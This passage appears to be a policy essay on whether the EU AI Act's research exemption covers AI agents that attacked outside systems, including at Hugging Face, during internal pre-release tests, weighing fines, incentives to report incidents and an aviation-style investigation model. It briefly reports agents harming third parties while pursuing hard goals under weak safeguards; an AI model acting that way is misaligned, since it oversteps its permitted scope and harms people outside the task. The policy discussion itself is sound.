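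The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce the risks of their models, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. But the Act exempts research, and the agents attacked outsiders during internal tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these attacks. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission might argue that the companies failed to properly assess the risks of their research.

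The two risk models lead to different views of the exemption for pre-release testing. If harm comes from rare faults, the law has good reason to leave room for these tests, since companies ought to find the faults before release. But if harm comes from combining capable agents with hard goals and weak safeguards, the exemption covers the setting where that combination is most common. The people who ran the affected systems at Hugging Face were not involved in the research.

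A fine would also change incentives, the focus of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense of "structural," by making it more expensive to skip precautions. But a company that expects to be fined for what it finds might have less reason to search its own old records, which is how Anthropic found its incidents.

Aviation reduces this problem by separating the investigation of accidents from decisions about liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board works out why an aircraft crashed but does not decide who is liable, and courts can't use its conclusions about the cause as evidence in a claim for damages. Independent investigators of AI incidents could work under a similar rule, but they would still depend on companies to report incidents that nobody else has noticed. Regulators would therefore probably also need to make reporting compulsory and punish concealment more heavily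 than the original failure.
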